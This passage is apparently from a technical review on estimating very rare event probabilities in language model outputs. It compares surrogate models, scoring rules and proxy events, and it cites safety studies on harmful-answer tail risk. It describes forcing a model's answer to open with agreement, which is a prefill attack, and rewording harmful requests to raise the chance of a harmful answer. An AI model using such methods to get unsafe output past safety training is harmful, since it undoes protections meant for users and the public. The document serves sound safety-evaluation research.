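Yang and colleagues built their reference probabilities to test Iterative Unalignment, an importance-sampling method that changes a language model's weights to make an event more common. They evaluated 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Continuations were 10, 30 or 50 tokens long for GPT-2 Small token events and 10 tokens long for Gemma-2. The tested methods had to count hits, with reweighting where needed, so they could not use the shortcut that produced the reference probabilities.

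Most of the events require a single token to appear. A smaller set requires three tokens, either in a given order with gaps allowed (ordered-sequence events) or in any order (conjunctive events). The team extended the first-hit identity to cover these. For an ordered-sequence event, the sum includes the last token's probability only at steps where the first two tokens have already appeared in order and the event is not yet complete. For a conjunctive event, it includes the missing token's probability at every step where exactly one token is missing.

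The last family uses a simple profanity classifier, which gives every token in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the tokens in the text, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The event occurs when the score exceeds a threshold. For this family, the team again estimated the probability by counting the samples in which the event occurred.

These are the rarest events they report for each setting:

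| Event | Continuations sampled | Reference probability | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, "ThumbnailImage" appears in 50 tokens | 1,024,000 | $3.97\times10^{-9}$ | 0.74% |
| Gemma-2, "meio" appears in 10 tokens | 1,024,000 | $1.08\times10^{-9}$ | 1.32% |
| GPT-2 Small, "the", "was", "connect" in that order in 10 tokens | 512,000 | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ | 7.16% |
| GPT-2 Small, the same three tokens in any order | 512,000 | $3.72\times10^{-6}$ | 9.17% |
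| GPT-2 Small, profanity score above 0.999 in 10 tokens | 512,000 | $8.59\times10^{-5}$ | 15.07% |
| GPT-2 Small, profanity score above 0.999 in 50 tokens | 512,000 | $1.44\times10^{-3}$ | 3.68% |
| Gemma-2, profanity score above 0.999 in 10 tokens | 512,000 | $6.25\times10^{-5}$ | 17.68% |

The single-token references are by far the best. Direct sampling would need about 4.6 trillion continuations to match the 0.74% error for "ThumbnailImage", roughly 4.5 million times the 1,024,000 that the team used. Those 1,024,000 continuations also provide a reference for every other token in the vocabulary. Generating them, at 50 tokens each, takes about six and a half hours on one graphics processor at the speed the team measured for GPT-2 Small.

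An error of 0.74% also implies that the standard deviation of the individual sums was about 7.5 times their average. Some contexts therefore suited the token much better than others, though in this sample no tiny group of texts dominated the result. Contexts the sample missed could still contribute a lot, because the error was calculated only from the sample.

The gain is smaller for the three-token events, because a continuation contributes nothing until two of the tokens have appeared. The reference has about 300 times less variance than counting hits in the same continuations for the ordered sequence, and about 60 times less for the conjunctive event. There is no gain for the profanity classifier, and the errors are as expected from 44 and 32 hits in the two 10-token settings. The profanity classifier is the only family with anything like a judge, and its references therefore go no lower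 than about $6\times10^{-5}$, while the single-token references reach $10^{-9}$.

### Computing the same events with a surrogate

A hidden Markov surrogate can compute its own exact probability for every token event in this suite. Nobody appears to have published the comparison, so what follows is an inference from how the two methods work.

For a single token, the backward pass from the two-state example works with any number of states and positions. It adds small numbers directly, which avoids the rounding error that can come from computing the probability that the token never appears and subtracting it from 1. If the token appears with probability $10^{-9}$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability that it never appears to exactly 1, so the subtraction gives zero.

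The three-token events need an automaton to record which targets have appeared. For an ordered sequence of three targets, four states are enough, one for each number of targets completed so far. A conjunctive event needs eight, one for each subset of the targets. The method in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* covers both cases. An automaton could also track the profanity classifier's running total if the tester first rounded the token weights to a coarse grid. The rounded classifier would then have to define the event for both models.

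The tester can then compare $S(E)$ with the reference. For "ThumbnailImage", the 95% confidence interval for $P(E)$ is about $3.91\times10^{-9}$ to $4.03\times10^{-9}$. If the surrogate gave $5\times10^{-9}$, the tester could tell it was about 26% too high.

This test would expose poor smoothing. In the earlier invented example, a token absent from the fitting data had a probability of about $1.3\times10^{-7}$ or $1.3\times10^{-9}$ at each position, depending on the smoothing constant. Over 50 positions, these become about $6.5\times10^{-6}$ and $6.5\times10^{-8}$. For "ThumbnailImage", the first would be about 1,600 times too high and the second about 16 times too high, even though the two surrogates would have nearly the same perplexity.

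The surrogate's estimate and the reference probability have to describe the same language model, prompt, length and decoding settings. The hidden Markov models of Yidou-Weng and colleagues imitate GPT-2 Large, so a tester with references for GPT-2 Small would have to fit a new surrogate to GPT-2 Small or produce new references for GPT-2 Large. If the sampler excludes unlikely tokens, the tester must use the probabilities that remain after the exclusion.

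### Why a harm judge offers no such shortcut

A tester can't merge a language model's texts by hidden state, and a harm judge adds a second obstacle. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* notes that a neural network that judges a text has no structure that would let a tester split its verdict into contributions from separate tokens. The first-hit identity avoids the need to merge texts by sampling the text before the event, but it still needs an event that can be split into contributions from separate tokens.

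For a token event, the text so far determines exactly which next token would complete the event, and the language model gives that token's probability. By contrast, a harm judge usually evaluates the finished text. A half-written set of instructions doesn't determine which next token will make the final verdict "unsafe", and a later sentence may reverse an earlier impression.

The tester could still remove the randomness of the last draw by taking each sampled continuation without its final token, trying all 50,257 possible final tokens, and applying the judge to each result. This would require a huge number of judgments and help little, because the last token rarely decides whether a text is harmful. Removing the randomness of earlier draws as well would mean averaging over every possible ending of a partial text, which is the problem the tester set out to avoid.

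Reference probabilities for judged events therefore come from counting, and they don't go nearly as low. Yang and colleagues report that the smallest nonzero reference probability in Angell and colleagues' work on harmful outputs was $10^{-4}$. Even at that level, estimating the probability with a 10% relative error requires judging about a million continuations.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's post on Wu and Hilton's study, suggests that "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This definition gives the event a definite probability, but finding it would still take a lot of computation.

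### What token events leave out

ARC calls single-token events unrealistic because a developer worried about a particular token could filter it out. The outputs people worry about are more likely to involve long passages of text or actions in the outside world. Yang and colleagues chose their tokens because their reference probabilities can be verified, and don't claim that the tokens are dangerous.

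Single-token tests also leave part of the surrogate untested. When the first-hit sum gives a precise reference, much of the event's probability comes from reasonably common contexts followed by one very unlikely token. A surrogate can estimate this probability accurately if it handles those contexts well and its emission table has sensible values for rare tokens. But an unsafe continuation may contain no rare tokens and instead become improbable gradually, through a series of slightly unlikely choices that lead to text unlike anything in the fitting data. A surrogate could pass every single-token test and still be badly wrong about such text.

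Three-token events are a slightly better test, since the surrogate must track what has already appeared. But the rarest ones in the suite begin with "the" and "was", which are among the most common words in English. Rarer first steps would make the test harder, but they would also make the reference probability less precise. If only a fraction $r$ of continuations complete all the steps before the last, then $n$ continuations give a relative standard error of at least about $1/\sqrt{nr}$. With a million continuations, this is about 3% when one in a thousand completes those steps, and about 32% when only one in 100,000 does.

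## How should an estimate be scored against a known small probability?

Testing a surrogate on a few hundred token events gives an estimate $S(E)$ and a reference value of $P(E)$ for each event. The tester then needs a rule for judging the surrogate from these pairs. Different rules can give opposite verdicts on the same estimates, mainly because they differ in how heavily they penalise estimates that are too low.

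### Why the usual scores fail

The most familiar rule is squared error, $(P-S)^2$, averaged over events. If an event has a probability of $10^{-5}$ and the surrogate's estimate is 10% too high, the squared error is $10^{-12}$. If a second event has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and the estimate is a hundred times the true value, the squared error is about $10^{-14}$. The 10% error on the more frequent event therefore adds about a hundred times more to the average than the hundredfold error on the rarer one.

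Squared error also penalizes estimates of zero too little. An estimate of zero has a squared error of $P^2$, while an estimate three times too high has a squared error of $4P^2$, so the tester would rank "this never happens" above a fairly good estimate. *The problem with the Brier score* makes the same criticism of the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), and adds that the problem gets worse as events get rarer.

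Scoring estimates against outcomes instead of known probabilities doesn't help. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, because it heavily penalises an extremely low forecast for something that then happens. But when 100,000 draws contain no hit, as in the earlier example, the total log score is about $-0.001$ for an estimate of $10^{-8}$, $-0.00001$ for $10^{-10}$ and 0 for an estimate of zero, so the lowest estimate scores best whatever the true probability is. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) advises checking before the test whether the expected amount of data is enough for a score to distinguish two forecasts, and in this example it isn't.

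An ordinary calibration plot has the same weakness. It groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the events in each group occurred. For events with probabilities near $10^{-8}$, that frequency would almost always be zero. Replacing observed frequencies with reference probabilities fixes this, but linear axes would still hide the errors. On a 10-centimetre axis running from 0 to $10^{-5}$, a probability of $10^{-9}$ lies a hundredth of a millimetre from zero.

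### Plotting the logarithms

A better plot puts $\log_{10}P(E)$ on the horizontal axis and $\log_{10}S(E)$ on the vertical axis, with one point per event. Correct estimates lie on the diagonal, and a point one unit below it is a tenfold underestimate, however rare the event is. Wu and Hilton plot their estimates this way, and they put estimates of zero along the bottom edge because zero has no logarithm.

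Each point should have error bars in both directions. The horizontal bar shows the uncertainty in the reference. For a reference based on five hits, the standard error is about 0.19 on the log scale, or a factor of about 1.6.

A surrogate with fixed tables gives the same answer every time, so it has no spread between runs to plot as a vertical bar. A tester could refit the surrogate several times, with fresh texts and different starting values, and plot the spread of the answers. A short bar would show only that the answer is repeatable. Parulekar and Liu ran two estimators five times on each of 264 targets, and found that the errors varied much less between runs than between tokens. In every setting they tested, the typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on the log scale, while the standard deviation of the errors between tokens was 0.6 to 3.1.

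### Itakura-Saito loss

To reduce the plot to a single number, Wu and Hilton use a loss based on a measure that Itakura and Saito published in 1968 in work on transmitting speech by telephone. For one event, it is

$$\frac{P}{S}-\ln\frac{P}{S}-1.$$

The loss is zero when $S=P$ and positive otherwise. It depends only on the ratio of $S$ to $P$, so a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of $10-\ln 10-1$, or about 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate gives $0.1+\ln 10-1$, or about 1.4. For hundredfold errors, the losses are about 94.4 and 3.6. When errors are large, the loss grows in proportion to the error factor for underestimates but only with its logarithm for overestimates.

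Wu and Hilton also chose this loss because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who is unsure of the probability gets the best expected score by reporting its expected value. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event's probability is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The expected value is about $5\times10^{-6}$, and reporting it minimises the expected Itakura-Saito loss. Squared error in the logarithm, $(\ln P-\ln S)^2$, is not proper in this sense. It is minimised in expectation by reporting $10^{-7}$, the midpoint on the log scale, which is 50 times lower. If there were one event of each kind and each were sampled a million times, the expected total number of hits would be about 10, but an estimate of $10^{-7}$ for both events would predict 0.2.

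*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that proper scoring rules encourage honest reports but can't make them correct. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) casts doubt on whether proper rules can assess the tails of forecasts at all, though its results concern forecasts of a numerical quantity, scored on outcomes, rather than estimates scored against a known probability.

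The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, because $P/S$ is then infinite. That may be a fair penalty for calling a possible event impossible, but it also makes the average loss infinite, so a method that returns zero for one of 256 events gets the same score as a method that returns zero for all of them. Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods often returned zero because they never found an input that produced the target. A hidden Markov surrogate can also return zero if its tables contain zeros, or if the computer rounds a very small product down to zero.

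### The fitted transformation

Wu and Hilton's solution was to adjust every estimate $x$ before scoring it, replacing it with

$$a\,x^{c}+b.$$

On the log-log plot, $a$ moves all the points up or down, $c$ stretches or compresses them vertically, and $b$ sets a floor that keeps every estimate above zero. They chose the three constants to minimise the Itakura-Saito loss, separately for each method and distribution of prompts. To avoid rewarding a fit to particular tokens, they used leave-one-out testing. They fitted the constants to the known probabilities of all the tokens but one, scored the remaining token, and repeated this until every token had been left out once.

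Parulekar and Liu objected in July 2026 that this gives the estimator help it wouldn't have in use. Even with one token left out, the transformation can be fitted to as many as 255 correct answers from the same distribution, while someone estimating the probability of an unsafe event has no such answers.

For a surrogate, the transformation could remove the error that the test is meant to find. If every estimate were exactly a thousand times too low, the fit would set $a=1{,}000$, $c=1$ and $b=0$, and the surrogate would get a perfect score. A fitted score shows whether the estimates put events in the right order with roughly the right spacing, but not whether an unadjusted $S(E)$ is accurate.

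### Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu's alternative leaves the estimates alone and changes the loss. They call it Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, after a general family of measures of the difference between two values. For one event it is

$$B(P,S)=\int_P^S (t-P)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The integral runs from the true value $P$ to the estimate $S$. At each point $t$ between them, it adds the distance from $P$ multiplied by a weight, $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$. If the weight were always 1, the result would be half the squared error. With a positive $\alpha$, the weight is largest near zero, so an underestimate is penalized more than an overestimate of the same size.

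The small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the weight, and therefore the loss, finite when the estimate is zero. The penalty for a zero estimate then depends on $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha=2$ and the shift of $3.3\times10^{-13}$ that Parulekar and Liu use for it, the loss is about 3,000 when the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and about 3 million when it is $10^{-6}$. When they varied the shift over four orders of magnitude, their main comparisons hardly changed, but the losses of the methods that often returned zero fell steeply as the shift grew.

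To combine many events, they multiply each loss by $P^{\alpha-2-\gamma}$ and take the average. With $\gamma=0$, this factor cancels the effect of the event's rarity, apart from a small distortion caused by the shift. A positive $\gamma$ gives rarer events more weight. With $\gamma=1$, an event with probability $10^{-9}$ counts 10,000 times as much as one with probability $10^{-5}$ and the same relative error. If the reference probabilities come from counting, a positive $\gamma$ also gives the most weight to the noisiest ones.

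The asymmetry parameter $\alpha$ controls how the loss treats underestimates compared with overestimates. Working out the integral with no shift and no rarity premium gives these costs:

| $\alpha$ | Related loss | Tenfold too low | Tenfold too high | Hundredfold too low | Hundredfold too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | squared error | 0.41 | 40.5 | 0.49 | 4,900 |
| 1 | log score | 1.4 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 94.4 |
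| 1.5 | none | 3.0 | 3.0 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | 94.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | none | 40.5 | 0.41 | 4,900 | 0.49 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest $\alpha=1.5$ with no rarity premium for a neutral comparison of methods. For an audit of catastrophic risks, they suggest an $\alpha$ between 3 and 6 and a $\gamma$ between 1 and 2.

They describe the loss as proper, and when $P$ is known exactly, the best estimate is $P$ at every setting. But the weighting can change the best report for a forecaster who is unsure of $P$. In the earlier example, where the probability is either $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$, the best report under the neutral setting is $10^{-7}$, the same as under squared log error. With $\gamma=0$, the weighting factor disappears only at $\alpha=2$, where the loss is Itakura-Saito apart from the shift.

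### How the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare two estimators on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Both use the model's activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each sampled activation into two parts and recombines parts from different samples as if they were independent. Parulekar and Liu's GA-AMLS fits a probability distribution to the activations, then multiplies the probabilities of passing each of several successive thresholds leading to the rare event.

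These are the average losses over the eight distributions of prompts, with $\gamma=0$:

| Model | QLD, $\alpha=1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha=1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha=2$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | about 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has the lower loss when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though the two methods nearly tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD has the lower loss on all three models. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, but this adds little to the loss at $\alpha=2$. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but sometimes far too low. At $\alpha=2$, an estimate ten thousand times too low has a loss of about 10,000, so one such token among 256 adds about 39 to the average.

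The result of even the neutral comparison depends on which events the tester includes. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS had a lower loss than QLD for tokens with 50 to 200 hits in the reference sample (20.7 against 50.6), but QLD had the lower loss for tokens with at least 2,000 hits, or a probability above about $5\times10^{-7}$ (14.9 against 89.2).

Dropping the fitted transformation matters even more. On the one-layer model, Wu and Hilton's gradient-based importance sampling had a fitted Itakura-Saito loss of 1.37, better than QLD's 1.70. Without the fit, at $\alpha=2$, importance sampling's loss was about 84,000 and QLD's was 7.9. Parulekar and Liu had also improved QLD's results by correcting an error in its code, but most of the gap comes from importance-sampling estimates that were zero or far too low, which the transformation had raised to a reasonable minimum.

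### The 95th-percentile log error

Yang and colleagues faced a different problem because they were scoring importance sampling, whose estimate changes from run to run. A common measure is the average of $(\hat P/P-1)^2$ over repeated runs, where $\hat P$ is the estimate from one run and $P$ is the known probability. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum being averaged, but an estimate ten times too high adds 81 and one a hundred times too high adds 9,801. Rare, extreme overestimates can therefore make up most of the true average, yet a test may not include any of them.

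For example, suppose an estimator returns half the true probability in 99.9% of runs and 500.5 times the true probability in the rest. It is unbiased, and its expected squared relative error is about 250. But a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of including none of the large overestimates, in which case the measured error is 0.25, a thousand times too small.

Yang and colleagues instead report the 95th percentile of the absolute log error, $|\log_{10}(\hat P/P)|$. A value of 1 means 95% of runs were within a factor of ten of the reference. They count an estimate of zero as an infinite error, but the percentile stays finite if fewer than 5% of runs return zero. In the example above, the 95th percentile is 0.3 whether or not the test includes an extreme run. Iterative Unalignment with 128 samples per estimate averaged 1.17 on this measure, a factor of about 15, over 60 GPT-2 Small events with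 probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$.

The percentile is stable because it ignores the size of the worst 5% of errors. For importance sampling, those errors come from unlucky runs, which a tester can guard against by repeating the estimate. A fitted surrogate has no such runs, so the tester would have to take the percentile over events instead. With 256 events, the surrogate could be wrong by any amount on 12 of them without affecting the score. The absolute value also hides whether the estimates are too high or too low.

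### Scoring a surrogate as an upper bound

A developer may only need $S(E)$ to be at least as high as the true probability. None of the averages above measures this directly. Suppose surrogates A and B are tested on 256 events. A's estimates are all ten times too high, while B's are exactly right on 255 events and a hundred times too low on one. B has the lower average Itakura-Saito loss (0.37, against 1.4 for A), and its 95th-percentile log error is zero. But only A's estimates are valid upper bounds on all 256 events.

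For this use, the tester should report how often the surrogate's estimate falls below the reference, along with the typical and largest shortfalls. In a check of GA-AMLS on 12 tokens with hexadecimal prompts, Parulekar and Liu counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. The share was 8%, or one token, with the heavy-tailed activation distribution they normally use, and 92% with a Gaussian distribution, which has much thinner tails.

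The tester should also report the typical overestimate, because a surrogate that always returned 1 would never fall short but would be useless. The scoring has to allow for noise in the references too. If a reference is based on five hits, even a perfect surrogate will fall below it about half the time. The surrogate clearly falls short only when $S(E)$ is below the lower end of the reference's confidence interval, and clearly passes only when $S(E)$ is above the upper end. The tester should count events in between separately as undecided.

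## What does agreement on more frequent events show?

A surrogate can score well on hundreds of events with known probabilities, but these don't include the unsafe event the developer is worried about. The tester has to use the events that can be checked (proxy events) to infer how accurate the surrogate is on the one that can't (the target event). The strength of that inference depends on what the proxies have in common with the target.

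### Four kinds of proxy

One kind is a looser version of the target, which is a more frequent event $A$ that contains it. If the target $E$ is a score above 0.999 on the profanity classifier that Yang and colleagues used, a score above 0.9 is a looser version. Every text in $E$ is also in $A$, so $P(E)=P(A)\,P(E\mid A)$, and the same holds for the surrogate. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

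$$\log_{10}\frac{S(E)}{P(E)}=\log_{10}\frac{S(A)}{P(A)}+\log_{10}\frac{S(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid A)}.$$

Testing the surrogate on $A$ measures only the first term on the right. If both models give $A$ a probability of $10^{-3}$, but one in 100,000 of the surrogate's texts in $A$ is also in $E$, compared with one in 1,000 of the language model's, the surrogate's estimate for $E$ is a hundred times too low even though its estimate for $A$ is exactly right.

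A tester can also keep the form of the event and change its content, for example by replacing a dangerous keyword with a harmless one. The surrogate then does the same kind of calculation, with the same smoothing and type of automaton. Token events are of this kind, and they are the only proxies whose probabilities a tester can find precisely down to $10^{-9}$. But texts that contain a harmless keyword may be unrelated to the texts in the target event.

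A third approach keeps the event but changes the conditions to make it common. The tester might raise the temperature, reword the prompt, or use a version of the model from before its safety training. Temperature is the easiest to change, but a hidden Markov model has no setting that reproduces the effect of temperature on the language model. The tester therefore has to fit a new surrogate to text sampled at the higher temperature, so the comparison tests the fitting method, not the tables that produced the original $S(E)$.

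A higher temperature also changes how much each text contributes to the event's probability. Suppose there are two routes to an unsafe text, each with a probability of $10^{-8}$ at temperature 1. One needs a single token with a probability of $10^{-8}$, and the other needs eight tokens in a row with a probability of 0.1 each. Each of these steps has only one alternative token. At temperature 2, the single unlikely token has a probability of about $10^{-4}$, while each of the eight tokens has a probability of 0.25, so the whole series has a probability of about $1.5\times10^{-5}$. The first route is then almost seven times as likely as the second, so a surrogate that handles only the first route well would look more accurate at temperature 2 than it is at temperature 1.

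The fourth kind of proxy keeps the event, prompt and temperature the same, but forces the text to begin in a way that makes the event likely.

### Forcing the opening of the text

Many unsafe answers probably begin with a phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here are the steps". Let $A$ be the event that the continuation opens with that phrase. The tester writes the phrase into the model's output and lets the model continue. Because a language model generates text from left to right, this samples from exactly the distribution of continuations given $A$, however unlikely the model was to choose that opening.

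In the running example, suppose $P(A)=10^{-6}$, which the tester can compute from the token probabilities. The tester then draws 10,000 continuations after the forced opening, and the judge marks 50 of them unsafe. That gives $P(E\mid A)\approx0.005$, with a relative standard error of 14%. The surrogate computes $S(E\mid A)$ without sampling. It processes the opening token by token, updating the probability of each hidden state, and runs the backward pass from there.

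This check tests the surrogate on text that is rare in its fitting data. An opening with a probability of $10^{-6}$ appears about 10 times in 10 million fitting texts, and most likely none of those 10 texts becomes unsafe. The check also tests for the weak response to earlier text that Yidou-Weng and colleagues found in a standard hidden Markov model. A surrogate whose predictions are the same after an agreement as after a refusal would make $S(E\mid A)$ far too low.

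What it can't test is everything that happens without the chosen opening:

$$P(E)=P(A)\,P(E\mid A)+P(\text{not }A)\,P(E\mid\text{not }A).$$

The first term is $10^{-6}\times0.005=5\times10^{-9}$. If the surrogate agrees on both factors, the forced opening accounts for half of the surrogate's total of $10^{-8}$, and texts that begin differently account for the other half. For example, the language model might present the same instructions as fiction, or start with a refusal and then reverse it. If the texts that begin differently actually have a total probability of $5\times10^{-7}$, the surrogate's total is about 50 times too low, even though the surrogate is right about everything the tester checked.

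Adding more openings narrows the gap, but only for openings the tester thinks of. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in importance sampling, where close agreement on the sampled event paths doesn't establish agreement on the paths the sample missed.

### The argument for transferring accuracy

A simple statistical argument supports trusting the target's estimate after enough successful proxy tests. Each event's shortfall is $\log_{10}(P/S)$, which is positive when the surrogate's estimate is too low. A tester measures the shortfall on 59 proxies, and the target's unknown shortfall brings the total to 60.

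Now assume that the 60 shortfalls are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*WATCH*, 2025). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition (*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) proves the rest by counting. All $60!$ orderings of the shortfalls are equally likely, and the target's shortfall is the largest in $59!$ of them, so the probability that it is the largest is $59!/60!=1/60$. If ties are possible, the probability that it is strictly larger than all the others is at most $1/60$.

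If the worst proxy estimate is 20 times too low, the tester can conclude with 98.3% confidence that $P(E)$ is at most 20 times $S(E)$. In the running example, $P(E)$ is then at most $2\times10^{-7}$, which is 150 times lower than the limit of $3\times10^{-5}$ from 100,000 draws in which $E$ never occurred. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can use the third-largest proxy shortfall instead of the largest, because the target's shortfall ranks among the top three with probability $3/60$. This makes the limit less sensitive to one or two unusual proxies.

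The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the errors and never samples the target, so it rests entirely on exchangeability. It also has two technical conditions. One, which *ConfHit* (2026) requires for the same kind of ranking, is that the scoring function be trained independently of the calibration data. Here, that means the tester must not use the proxies to fit or adjust the surrogate. Tuning the smoothing constant until the proxies agree would reduce the shortfall on the 59 proxies, but not necessarily on the target.

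The other condition is that the $1/60$ is an average over the calibration scores that might have arisen, and need not hold for the ones actually observed, as *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) points out for guarantees of this type. The proxies in a set may all have small shortfalls by luck. If the events are independent draws from one population, about 5% of possible sets of 59 proxies ($0.95^{59}$) leave more than a 5% chance that the next event has a larger shortfall than any of them.

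### Why the target differs from its proxies

A surrogate with fixed tables has one fixed error on each event, so the only randomness is in how the events were picked. The developer picked the target because it is unsafe and rare, and the tester picked the proxies because they can be measured. The errors would be exchangeable if the tester had instead drawn 60 events at random from some collection and then chosen one of them at random to be the target.

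LeBrun and colleagues found that fitted neural models underestimated the probabilities of rare sentences more than those of common ones. If hidden Markov surrogates behave similarly, rarity alone makes the rarest of the 60 events more likely than any other to have the largest shortfall, so the events can't be treated as interchangeable.

Safety training adds a difference that is harder to match. A token such as "ThumbnailImage" is rare because it seldom fits ordinary text, whereas a dangerous answer would be a natural reply to a request for one if developers had not trained the model to avoid it. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that such training can suppress unsafe behaviour without eliminating it.

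*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may have been harmless, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The ranking of models also changed as more draws revealed rarer harmful answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had fewer requests with a harmful answer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after 1,000 draws per request.

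Training that suppresses unsafe output could make a surrogate's estimate too low or too high, and harmless proxies do not reveal either error. The estimate will probably be too low if none of the surrogate's hidden states represents a model that has begun to comply, because the surrogate would then not capture how readily one unsafe sentence leads to the next. It may be too high if the surrogate builds it from words that are common in harmless text, because it would then not capture how strongly training has lowered the probability of that particular combination.

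Proxies and targets also differ in how often they appear in the fitting data. A proxy with a probability of $10^{-5}$ appears about 100 times in 10 million texts, so the surrogate is fitted to some examples of it, while a target at $10^{-8}$ probably doesn't appear at all. Very rare token events match the target in this respect, but their content is harmless. Forced openings match the target's content, but they test the surrogate only after the most improbable step has happened. No available proxy seems to match the target in rarity, content and absence from the fitting data all at once.

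*ConformalGuard* (2026) allows for a limited difference between the calibration and test distributions by adding their total variation distance $\varepsilon$ to the bound. This distance is the largest gap between the two distributions' probabilities for the same set of outcomes. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the chance that the target has the largest shortfall could be about 22% instead of 1.7%. But estimating $\varepsilon$ would require a sample of errors on events like the target, and the tester has none.

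The tester can partly check exchangeability by setting aside the measurable event that most resembles the target and seeing where its shortfall ranks among the others. *WATCH* treats an extreme rank as evidence against exchangeability, so a largest shortfall for that event would count against the argument. A middling rank would support the argument, but less strongly, because the target is rarer than the event tested.

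### Proxies used in practice

Researchers often choose proxies for convenience. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* studies texts with extreme readability scores and uses the number of immediately repeated tokens as a proxy. The researchers chose it because they had noticed that such texts were highly repetitive, and because many software libraries already count repeats efficiently. They could look at examples of the rare texts before choosing the proxy, which someone validating a surrogate for an unseen event can't do.

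The best-known safety example comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to forecast how often users would get harmful information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each prompt, they needed the probability of a useful answer, and they considered three substitutes:

- the probability of one fixed sentence that contains the harmful information
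- the probability of a key word in that sentence, such as the name of an ingredient, when the model has already produced the words before it
- the share of sampled answers that contain the key word anywhere

A single pass through the model gives the first two. The key-word probability is a forced-opening proxy, and Jones and colleagues note that it assumes an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. The sampled share is closest to what they wanted to measure, but estimating it takes much more compute. They removed every prompt that contained the key word to simulate an attacker who doesn't already have the information.

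Producing the fixed sentence is a narrower event than the one Jones and colleagues cared about. The sentence contains the key word, so its probability can't exceed the probability that the word appears somewhere in the answer, and it may be far smaller. They acknowledge that many other sentences convey the same information, including reorderings of its words. They used the substitutes that take less compute for most experiments because they aimed to test a forecasting method.

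Jones and colleagues also tested their forecasting method on the sampled share. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 answers for substances where fewer than 10 prompts had produced a hit, and found that their forecasts remained accurate. This supports the forecasting method on a broader event, but it doesn't show that the substitutes measure harm. They also used the key word to decide which sampled answers counted as useful, so a refusal that mentions the ingredient counts as a success, while correct instructions that use a synonym don't. They don't report a prompt-by-prompt comparison of the three quantities, so a reader can't tell whether a prompt that makes the fixed sentence ten times as likely also makes a useful answer ten times as likely.

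Angell and colleagues later objected that this work was limited to handcrafted proxies, and used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a judge finds an answer harmful. The objection is fair for the fixed sentences but applies less to the sampled answers, which could take any form, although the researchers still chose each key word by hand. A judge's verdict is also a proxy for harm, but it can cover answers that nobody wrote down in advance.

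Yang and colleagues cite the key words of Jones and colleagues as a precedent for their own token events. The precedent shows that safety researchers use events of this form, but not that accuracy on one word carries over to another, or to harmful content in general.

A hidden Markov surrogate could compute all three substitutes exactly, including the probability that the key word appears anywhere, which Jones and colleagues had to estimate by sampling. A tester could therefore make the missing comparison for both the surrogate and the language model, and check whether the surrogate matches the language model on the sizes of the three quantities and the relationships between them.

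### How much a change of wording matters

Even if a surrogate estimate perfectly matches the probability of the right event, it may do so for only one prompt. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each paraphrase and found that rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude.

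For one request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated harm probability of $1.3\times10^{-7}$. The most harmful of the 25 paraphrases raised it to 0.28, about two million times higher. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the same model's estimate rose from $1.4\times10^{-7}$ to $1.4\times10^{-3}$, a factor of 10,000.

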